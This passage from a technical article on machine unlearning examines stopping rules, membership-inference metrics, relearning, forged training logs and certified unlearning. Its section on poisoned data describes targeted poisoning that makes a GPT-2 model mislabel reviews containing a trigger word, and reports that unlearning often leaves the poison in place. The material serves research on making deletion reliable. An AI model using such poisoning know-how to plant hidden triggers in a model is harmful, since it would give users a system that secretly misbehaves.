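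The table gives some of MUSE's results on the news articles. The AUC column is calculated from the PrivLeak scores, with forgotten examples as the positive group. The last two columns show how closely the model's answers to questions about the articles match the correct ones. NPO is negative preference optimization, a gentler method related to gradient ascent.

| Model | PrivLeak | AUC | Answers on forgotten articles | Answers on retained articles |
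|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | 0.999 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.53 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | +5.2% | 0.51 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with retain-set training | +108.1% | 0.02 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO | +24.4% | 0.42 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, kept close to the original on the retain set | −95.8% | 0.98 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

Plain gradient ascent has the best PrivLeak score of the eight methods tested, only just outside the accepted range, and it produced a model that can't answer a single question. Its AUC is also closer to 0.5 than the retrained model's, so a rule that aimed for chance level would prefer the ruined model to a perfect one. Most of the others are at one extreme or the other. (The paper labels one of them, Who's Harry Potter, as under-unlearned on the news articles, but its score of +109.6% means the opposite by the paper's own definition.)

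On the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent and NPO again produced models that answered no questions, yet they scored about −25%, which counts as under-unlearning. The retrained model's AUC may have been about 0.67 in MUSE's direction, which would explain the score. A broken model with an AUC of 0.5 would then score −25%, even though it retained no knowledge of the books.

PrivLeak needs a retrained model, so it couldn't have stopped these runs in a real deployment, and Lee and colleagues didn't use it for stopping. They stopped the methods based on gradient ascent and NPO at the first epoch where the model's answers on the retain set became worse than the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if that never happened. This rule also needs a retrained model, and it worked badly. On the news articles, gradient ascent's retain-set score must have fallen from at least 55.0 to zero within one epoch,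 or the rule would have stopped it sooner. On the books, the original model scored 66.9 and the retrained one 74.5, so the stopping condition was met before unlearning began, and nearly any run would have stopped after one epoch.

A good PrivLeak score doesn't mean that the model has forgotten the facts in the text. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) used a small language model to invent and refine unlearning objectives, including the number of epochs for each. On the news articles, the best objective had a PrivLeak of +4.4%, within MUSE's accepted range. But the unlearned model scored 51.2 on questions about the forgotten articles, closer to the original model's 63.9 in MUSE than to the retrained model's 33.3. Min-K% Prob depends on the probabilities a model gives to an article's wording, and these can fall while the model can still answer questions about the events. An objective that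 EvoMU found for another benchmark had a PrivLeak of −99.8% on the news articles, so a number of epochs that suits one task may not suit another.

### When the detector starts near chance

In MUSE, the detector started with a strong signal because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on a fairly small collection of articles. The PaLM 2 experiment described earlier also used fine-tuning data. Text from *pretraining*, the initial training on a huge corpus, is much harder to detect.

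*Excess Separability* (2026) describes tests by Duan and colleagues in which several detectors did barely better than chance on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the vast training data, in which the models saw each text only about once, and to near-duplicates, which blur the line between members and non-members. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that a lightly edited copy of a training text may contain the same sensitive information without matching the original string. A person who asks for deletion probably cares about that information, whichever copy the model learned it from.

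Some of the better membership inference results in the literature probably reflect differences between the texts to be removed and the held-out texts. Suppose a newspaper wants its 2019 articles removed, and the developer uses articles from 2026 as the held-out set. The model assigns lower probability to the later articles because they describe events and people absent from its training data, so a detector can separate the two groups even on a model retrained without the 2019 articles.

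*OLMo-Detect* (2026) tries to remove such differences by matching members and non-members on text quality, date and wording. A second version matches only the number of texts and tokens, so researchers can see how much a detector's performance depends on these differences. A developer could choose a held-out set for unlearning in the same way.

However, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that strong attacks can succeed on pretrained language models, though with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. They ran LiRA, the per-example attack, on models with up to a billion parameters. But LiRA needs reference models, and nobody is likely to pretrain dozens of large language models to decide when to stop unlearning one.

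When the membership signal is weak, the AUC starts close to the level at which unlearning should stop. If the true AUC is 0.53 before unlearning and the developer tests 200 texts from each group, about 15% of readings will be at or below 0.50 by chance, so a rule that stops at 0.50 could end the run before any unlearning happens. Pooling evidence from many texts helps, but it also makes any mismatch between the groups easier to detect.

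*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models forget personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses. In one run, the Min-K% AUC was 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards. A rule to stop once the AUC was 0.5 or lower would have ended this run before the first step. A rule to keep the model with the AUC closest to 0.5 would also have kept the original, because unlearning moved the AUC slightly further from 0.5.

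Chen and colleagues conclude that Min-K% can't detect whether unlearning has happened. The two readings don't quite establish this, since a method that changed very little would produce the same readings, and they also find that most methods leave much of the private information recoverable. Their stronger argument is that Min-K% scores a whole text, while the harm comes from a model producing one particular phone number, whether or not the text around it was in the training data. They instead measure how far the log-probability of the private tokens has fallen since the original model. This measure focuses on the right tokens, but it always counts a larger fall as better, so using it to decide when to stop requires a target value from somewhere else.

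Membership inference can help a developer more with memorised text and fine-tuning data. Text that a model has memorised, like the passages that Jang and colleagues chose, is easy to detect even if it comes from pretraining. For fine-tuning data, the developer may still have the model from before fine-tuning, which never trained on those examples. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) builds a detector by comparing a fine-tuned model with such a reference model. The reference model's loss on each text could also serve as a rough target, although that model hasn't learned what a retrained model would learn from the retain set.

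### Facts that also appear in the retain set

Real documents overlap, so a newspaper may ask a company to remove its report of an earthquake while the model can still learn the same facts from an encyclopedia. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to test this situation. It consists of five documents about invented professors, each written in a different style. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes twelve who appear nowhere else. When the model has to forget one document, it should lose that document's wording and its twelve unique professors, but keep the sixty that the other documents also describe.

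The researchers tracked the models across epochs. Most methods removed the exact wording, but the models could still answer many questions about the twelve professors. As those answers got worse, answers about the sixty shared professors generally got worse too. The following results are for the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3. Privacy leakage has the same formula and sign as PrivLeak but uses *Min-K%++*, a version of Min-K% that adjusts each token's log-probability for what is normal at that position in the text.

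| Model | Facts to forget | Shared facts to keep | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | −100% |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | +86.1% |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | −45.0% |
| NPO, kept close to the original on the retain set | 30.4 | 52.7 | +21.1% |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | −98.6% |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | +193.8% |

RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forgotten text, and the task-vector method subtracts the weight change that further training on the forget set would cause. After gradient ascent, the model still retained far too many of the facts it should have lost, which suggests continuing. But the detector's score indicated that the document was already too unfamiliar, which suggests stopping earlier, so no stopping point on such a run can satisfy both measures.

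The results also imply that 0.5 was the wrong target. A leakage of +193.8% means that the task-vector model's AUC was 2.94 times the retrained model's. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the retrained model's was at most 0.34, which becomes at least 0.66 if the forgotten examples are treated as positive. The retrained model's other training data covers most of the same professors, so the forgotten document resembles text it was trained on. By the same calculation, the NPO model, with a leakage of +21.1%, had an AUC of at least 0.59 with the forgotten examples as positive. Its AUC was already below the retrained model's, but a developer aiming for 0.5 would have continued unlearning.

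Jeung and colleagues stopped each method at the first epoch where its score on facts found only in the retain set fell below 70. The original model scored 88.7. Gradient ascent stopped after three epochs and RMU after thirty, so the rule adapts well to methods that work at different speeds. But the researchers checked the score only once per epoch, and some models' scores had fallen to about 51 by the time training stopped. The rule also lets the score fall well below the retrained model's 84.8 before it stops a run.

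*Retain deviation* is the size of the same relative difference in AUC when the detector compares retained text with held-out text. NPO had a retain deviation of 6.4%, above the accepted limit of 5%, while its privacy leakage still indicated under-unlearning. The damage had therefore started before the forgetting was complete. The retain-set control suggested earlier would help reveal this.

### Data from small groups

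Most tests choose the forget set at random, so it rarely includes unusual people. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this makes unlearning look better than it is. It defines a minority as any group that shares a value that is rare in the training data. For example, in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, phone numbers with Houston's area code occur 135,307 times, while a number with Allentown's occurs only once.

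Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on three versions of the data, in which the forget set was a random sample of emails, the same emails with the area code changed to the rarest one, or real emails with rare area codes. The first two versions allow a clean comparison because only the area code differs. The table shows PrivLeak for GPT-2, a small language model, with Min-K% as the detector. They treat the forgotten examples as positive, so here a score *above* zero means under-unlearning.

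| Method | Random emails | Same emails, rarest area code | Real emails with rare area codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |

Langevin unlearning, which adds noise during both training and unlearning, reduced leakage much more than SCRUB did, but the emails with rare area codes were still easier to identify. Wei and colleagues report that leakage was at least 20% higher for minority data in most of their tests. Much of that difference existed before unlearning, and the methods failed to remove it.

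The results for Llama 2, a larger model, are less consistent. With gradient ascent, the scores were −0.625 for random emails and −0.517 for those with rare area codes. Both groups had gone far past the target, the random emails further. This is consistent with minority data taking longer to forget, but it also means the minority had the smaller leakage at that point. With other methods, changing the area code sometimes pushed the score further below zero.

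An average can hide leakage in a small group, so Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the largest leakage, in either direction, across the three versions. During a run, a developer would do the equivalent by tracking rare and common examples separately. But the readings for a small group will be noisy, and the developer first has to know which characteristics are rare.

### Testing the metrics themselves

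None of these three benchmarks used membership inference to end a run. MUSE and DUSK monitored the model's remaining knowledge of the retain set. Wei and colleagues stopped when the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) rose by more than one point on its training data, or when the computing budget ran out. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) considered using privacy metrics to tune unlearning methods but decided this was impractical because the metrics need a retrained model and well-matched held-out data.

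They also tested how trustworthy the metrics are. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model with the information to be forgotten and 30 without it. A metric's *faithfulness* is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random model trained with the information than to one trained without it. They then took unlearned models that had passed a metric and checked whether the result held after *quantization*, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, and after relearning, in which the model trains on the forgotten data again. A robust metric gets a score close to 1.

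| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantization | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Loss-based membership inference | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Extraction strength, the best metric overall, measures how little of an answer a model must be given to complete the rest exactly. Exact memorization, the second best, is essentially the memorization accuracy that Jang and colleagues used in 2022 to decide when to stop unlearning.

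Min-K% was very good at distinguishing models trained on the information from those that weren't. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what score a developer should aim for. The low figure for quantization is a more immediate problem, because a model could pass the test at full precision and fail it after the developer quantizes it for release. Developers should therefore run the detector on the version they intend to deploy.

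The ranking may not hold for other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a similar study of a model that handles both pictures and text, found that the membership metrics were less robust to relearning than to quantization, the reverse of the result for Min-K%.

Extraction metrics are easier to use during a run because they need neither held-out data nor a retrained model. But a developer who tries to make extraction as hard as possible will overshoot. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods using two scores. The forgetting score combines several memorization metrics, with higher values meaning more forgetting. The privacy score combines several membership tests, with 1 meaning that the results match the retrained model's. Gradient difference (ascent with retain-set training) had the highest forgetting score, 0.97, but a privacy score of 0.003. SimNPO, a simplified version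 of NPO, had the best privacy score, 0.63, and a forgetting score of only 0.32, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.31.

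## Traces that outputs do not show, and guarantees set in advance

Most of the detectors discussed so far compare a model's outputs on forgotten and unseen examples. Those outputs can match while the weights still carry traces of the forget set. Evidence of this comes from training the model again, planting data in advance, or examining the model both before and after unlearning. Certified methods set the number of unlearning steps by proof, without using a detector.

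### Forgotten material that comes back quickly

Suppose two models both give the contributor's horse photograph a loss of 1.4. One was retrained without the photograph, and the other learned it and then unlearned it. If a few steps of training on the photograph lower the second model's loss much faster than the first's, the second model's weights still held something that the loss didn't show.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn this idea into a measure. Let $\ell_t$ be the average loss on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning, and $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest loss that relearning can reach. The *relearning convergence delay* over $K$ steps is

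$$\text{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} (\ell_t - \ell_{\min}).$$

A small total means the forgotten material returns quickly. If $\ell_{\min}$ is zero and each step halves a loss of 1.4, the total approaches 2.8. If each step removes only a tenth of the loss, it approaches 14.

The total also depends on where the loss starts, which is awkward for a stopping rule. If a model has overshot to a loss of 6 and the loss then halves at every step, the total is 12, almost as high as the slow learner's 14. Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better and add noise to the weights to lengthen it. But for a deletion request, the right delay is the retrained model's, which may be short because that model has already learned a lot about horses.

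A developer without a retrained model could train a copy of the unlearned model on equal numbers of forgotten and held-out pictures and compare how fast the two losses fall. In a retrained model, they should fall at about the same rate if the two sets are well matched. (The developer then has to delete the copy, which has learned the forget set all over again.)

In one of Tran and Woo's experiments, an image classifier had to forget a random 30% of its Tiny-ImageNet training data. After unlearning with SCRUB, the model scored 0.874 on a membership-inference attack, the same as the retrained model. But SCRUB did poorly on relearning delay, as did further training on the retain set.

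This trace did show in the model's outputs, since the SCRUB model got 64% of the forgotten pictures right, against 47% for the retrained model. The attack was also very insensitive, since every method in the comparison scored between 0.869 and 0.877. The experiment is better evidence against that particular attack than against output tests in general.

The PrivUn benchmark gives stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues tested 19 ways of making a language model forget personal details, then checked whether fine-tuning brought the details back. Most methods had mainly changed the final layers and left features in the middle of the network largely intact, so the details were easy to recover. Sharma and colleagues had seen an image classifier escape detection by a simulated auditor in much the same way. Even with the two remedies Chen and colleagues propose, the models revealed 32% and 30% of the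 details after fine-tuning. Some of these details may have been guessed, because work email addresses often follow a pattern that a model can learn from a few examples, though phone numbers are much harder to guess.

The speed of relearning also depends on the training algorithm. Tran and Woo measured it for versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion that had unlearned nudity. The versions with added noise produced less nudity but relearned it slightly faster, the opposite of the result for classifiers. For one method, adding both noise and gradient ascent lowered the nudity score from 0.50 to 0.25 and the relearning delay from 530 to 507. Tran and Woo suspect the cause is Adam, the training algorithm they had to use for the generator instead of plain gradient descent. A measured delay therefore means little unless the developer also states how the relearning was done.

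Quick relearning matters most when outsiders can train the model, either because the company publishes the weights or because it sells fine-tuning as a service. A stopping rule based only on the model's outputs can't exclude quick relearning.

### Poisoned data that survives unlearning

*Data poisoning* means altering a small part of the training data so that the model misbehaves. It makes a good test of unlearning because the researcher knows what effect the data had and can check whether it is gone. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews. They gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples and allowed each method up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training.

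One kind of poison lowers accuracy on everything. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 1,250 poisoned pictures, averaged over eight runs:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 69.6% |
| Further training on the retain set | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% |
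| Full retraining | 89.2% |

Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB fails completely against this kind of poison, which seems too harsh because SCRUB recovered most of the lost accuracy. Gradient ascent left the model no more accurate than chance.

Targeted poison is more troubling for a stopping rule. It makes an image classifier mislabel one chosen picture, or a language model mislabel any review containing a trigger word, while the model otherwise works normally. The chosen picture is in neither the forget set nor the held-out set, so a detector that compares those two sets does not test it. Further training on the retain set, the best approximate method in the table, typically failed to remove targeted poison even though test accuracy stayed competitive. Gradient ascent reduced it in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

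A third kind does no damage and serves only as a marker. The researchers add faint random noise $\xi$ to a training picture and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they take the original, clean picture and calculate $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. They then measure how well the gradient lines up with the noise:

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{s\,\lVert g\rVert},$$

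where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a model that never met this noise, $I$ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training on the noisy picture shifts the mean upwards.

Most of the eight methods looked close to perfect under a standard loss-based attack, but the noise test showed that none had fully removed the marked pictures from the image classifier. The traces can be very faint in any one picture but unmistakable across the whole set. If the mean of $I$ is 0.16, a detector that uses $I$ to judge single pictures would have an AUC of only 0.54. But over 750 pictures, which is 1.5% of CIFAR-10's training data, that mean is more than four standard errors above zero.

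The noise test also avoids the calibration problem that affects most stopping rules, because the developer knows its target is zero without needing a retrained model or a held-out set. A mean below zero would presumably indicate overshooting. However, the test only works on pictures that somebody marked before training, so it can't help with a request to delete ordinary photographs from an existing model.

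Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poison persists, and they support both with small linear models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean data can't move the weights back. If the second explanation is right, methods that only train on the retain set will leave this kind of trace however long they run.

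*MUBox* (2025) also found that success varies a good deal with the type of poison and the setting. One method handled 2,500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures but could not maintain test accuracy with 5,000. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* considers a developer who has found only some of the poison. When 1% of the training data was manipulated, removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining from scratch did not remove the harm. SSD, which shrinks the weights most relevant to the forget set, removed one type of poison when given a tenth of the manipulated examples. So a surviving effect may mean that the forget set was incomplete, and a developer who wants to remove the harm may want something other than a copy of the retrained model.

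### Comparing the model before and after

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to study what an outsider can learn about a deleted example by comparing the model before and after unlearning. It predates the attack by Fu and colleagues, which also uses two versions of a model, and comes from a different group than PrivUn.

The most striking result came from a decision tree that generalised well. Ordinary membership inference on the original model had an AUC close to 0.5, so before the deletion an outsider could learn almost nothing about who was in the training data. An attacker who had both the original and retrained models achieved an AUC of 0.89, and in 85% of cases was more confident about an example's membership than with one model. The deletion exposed the removed data, even though the new model was retrained without it.

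A stopping rule based only on the final model will miss this leak. The attack itself is useless as a stopping signal because it rates an unchanged model as the safest. A developer who used it to decide when to stop would stop immediately.

Differential privacy and returning only the predicted label, two of the defences that Fu and colleagues tried, also worked against this attack. So did temperature scaling, which makes the probabilities less extreme. Returning only the highest probability did not stop the attack, nor did deleting several examples together or adding new data at the same time. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, by Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, shows that even perfect retraining can expose the people who stay in the data.

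### The same weights with or without the photograph

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) make a more radical objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They argue that inspecting a model's weights cannot establish that it has unlearned an example, because training can produce the same weights with or without that example.

The argument starts from how training works. Each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. In a model with one weight, a batch with gradients of 3 and 1 moves the weight exactly as far as a batch with gradients of 2.5 and 1.5. Now suppose a company keeps a log of its training run, with the weights $w_t$ and the batch $B_t$ at every step. An auditor accepts the log if repeating each step gives almost the recorded result:

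$$\lVert w_{t+1} - \text{step}(w_t, B_t)\rVert \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ allows for small numerical differences between computers. If the company can replace every batch that contains the contributor's photograph with one that doesn't, and each step still passes, it has a valid record of reaching the same weights without the photograph. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They prove that it is possible under certain conditions and also carry it out on standard models and datasets.

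If "unlearned" means "has weights that training without the photograph could produce", the original model already qualifies and the company can leave it unchanged. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so a company can only show that it ran a suitable one. Showing this requires an outside audit or verifiable computation. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a form of verifiable computation that uses cryptography to prove that a company ran the unlearning procedure, with added protection against two known kinds of forging.

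Forging is harder than it first seemed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much repeated runs of the same step differ because of hardware and software. The errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets $\tau$ sensibly would catch them. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that data points able to imitate a given gradient are extremely rare. They conclude that forged data would have to look unusual, which an auditor could notice. Rarity is a weaker argument than measured error, because a forger searches for suitable data rather than drawing it at random.

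These replies make false logs easier to expose, but they don't show that a model's history can be read from its final weights. Still, the original conclusion that forging invalidates all existing approximate methods seems too strong. The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition already concerns procedures, since it compares how *often* each outcome occurs with unlearning and with retraining. Doing nothing fails that comparison. Suppose 90% of original models give the horse photograph a loss below 0.2, but only 2% of retrained models do. A single model with a loss of 0.1 could have come from either procedure, but a loss below 0.2 is 45 times as likely after doing nothing as after retraining.

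Detectors can still test what a company says about its procedure. A low loss on the contributor's photograph is evidence against the company's claim that it removed the photograph, and low losses on many photographs can make the claim untenable. A normal loss is much weaker evidence that it did. Detectors can also measure what an outsider can learn from the released model, which may matter more to the person who asked for deletion than how the company produced the weights. If the weights were just as likely to arise without the photograph, an outsider cannot tell from them whether it was in the training data.

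### A number of steps fixed by proof

For some simple models, we can calculate how many steps are enough. The loss must be *strongly convex*, which means it curves upwards in every direction by at least some positive amount $\mu$, and *smooth*, which means its curvature never exceeds some limit $L$. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is a common example.

With such a loss, as noted earlier, gradient descent on the retain set leads to the retrained model. In a direction with curvature $c$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta c$. The best fixed step size is $\eta = 2/(L+\mu)$, which makes the steepest and shallowest directions shrink equally fast. After $t$ steps,

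$$\lVert \theta_t - \theta_*\rVert \le \left(\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}\right)^{t} \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta_*$ is the retrained one, and $\kappa = L/\mu$ is the *condition number*.

With a condition number of 10, each step leaves at most 9/11, or 82%, of the distance. Reducing it a hundredfold takes

$$\frac{\log 100}{\log(11/9)} \approx 23 \text{ steps}.$$

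The smaller step size of $1/L$ leaves 90% each time and takes 44 steps. With a condition number of 100, even the best step size takes about 230 steps.

The developer also needs to know how far the original model is from the retrained one, and can bound this distance without retraining. The original model minimizes the training loss, so the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, and the retained ones exactly balance the forgotten ones. If the developer removes $m$ of $n$ examples and no gradient is longer than $G$, the starting distance is at most $mG/\big((n-m)\mu\big)$. For example, removing 100 examples and keeping 10,000, with $G = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, gives a distance of at most 1.

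Gradient descent never quite arrives, so the last step is to add random noise to the weights. If the noise is much larger than the remaining distance, nobody can tell whether the model underneath is the unlearned or the retrained one. For a remaining distance $r$, the standard formula for Gaussian noise in differential privacy gives

$$\sigma = \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the example works out like this:

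| Steps | Largest remaining distance | Noise on each weight, $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 23 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 46 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The privacy is the same in every row. Even the best possible test of the weights could tell the unlearned model from a retrained one with the same noise only about 52% of the time. Extra steps reduce the noise, which makes the model more accurate. The developer can choose 23 or 46 steps before starting, depending on how much noise the model can tolerate. The developer can't go too far, because every step leads towards the retrained model.

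### Certificates for deep networks

Nearly every part of this argument fails for deep networks. Their loss has flat and downward-curving directions, so $\mu$ isn't positive and the condition number has no useful value. Gradient descent on the retain set need not lead to the retrained model, since the original model may already fit that set. Common networks also have sharp corners that violate smoothness, and even when a smoothness bound exists, it is usually impractical to compute for a large network.

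Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee that needs none of these properties. Their method first shrinks the original weights, if necessary, to a maximum length $C_0$. It then trains on the retain set, cuts every gradient to a maximum length $C_1$, and adds fresh noise at each step. The limits on length replace the assumptions about curvature, since they control how far apart two runs can be, whatever the loss looks like. In the simplest version, $T$ steps of size $\gamma$ give $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if the noise at each step has the variance

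$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\, T}\,(C_0 + C_1\gamma T)^2.$$

The variance is smallest at $T = C_0/(\gamma C_1)$, so here too the developer can calculate the number of steps in advance. With $C_0 = C_1 = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, the number of steps is 1,000.

This formula requires a lot of noise. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise on every weight must have a standard deviation of 0.64. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector from one step would be about 640 times as long as the vector of original weights. The paper uses a tighter formula in practice and reports better results than earlier baselines. But the amount of noise required may explain why Sarmasarkar and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ as high as 100,000 when they audited a method of this type.

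In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied this kind of noisy training to a small vision transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it. The model's certificate is still valid, because the proof compares the model with a retrained one that has gone through the same noisy procedure and would also lose its accuracy.

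They also argue that guarantees of this type require so much computation because the proof covers every possible starting point, including random weights. Suppose the method produces a poor model only 5% of the time when it starts from the original model. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, it can produce a poor model at most 14% of the time when it starts from random weights. But a procedure that usually turns random weights into a good model is a way of training from scratch, so the method can't have guaranteed good accuracy and also be much faster than retraining. The argument applies only to guarantees that hold regardless of where the run starts, so it doesn't rule out narrower ones.

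Dolgova and Stich's own method is narrower in this sense. It replaces the limit $C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models, which is usually much smaller. It also divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. The noise on each weight has the same variance as before, but with 100 equal blocks, each step disturbs the model only a tenth as much. The number of steps per block again comes from a formula that uses only the chosen settings and the estimated distance. Typical settings might give 229 steps per block, or 2,290 for ten blocks.

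On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, and standard forgetting tests detected no problem. But the guarantee holds only if the estimated distance from a retrained model is right, and nobody has that model. *SoK* (2026), a survey, still describes noisy fine-tuning as the usual way to get certificates for deep networks, so this approach is probably close to the best currently available.

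A developer can't simply combine a certificate with a detector-based stopping rule. The proof by Koloskova and colleagues assumes that the noisy steps never use the forget set. If the developer runs a detector on the forget set and stops early because of the reading, the forget set has influenced the result and the proof no longer applies. Fixing the number of steps in advance also avoids a weakness of methods whose running time depends on the data. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that malicious users can supply training data that makes some certified methods much slower when the users later ask for its deletion.

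The detector is still worth running after the certified procedure finishes. A programming error that leaves out the noise would void the guarantee without any visible fault, but a detector that performs well above the certified limit would show that something had gone wrong.
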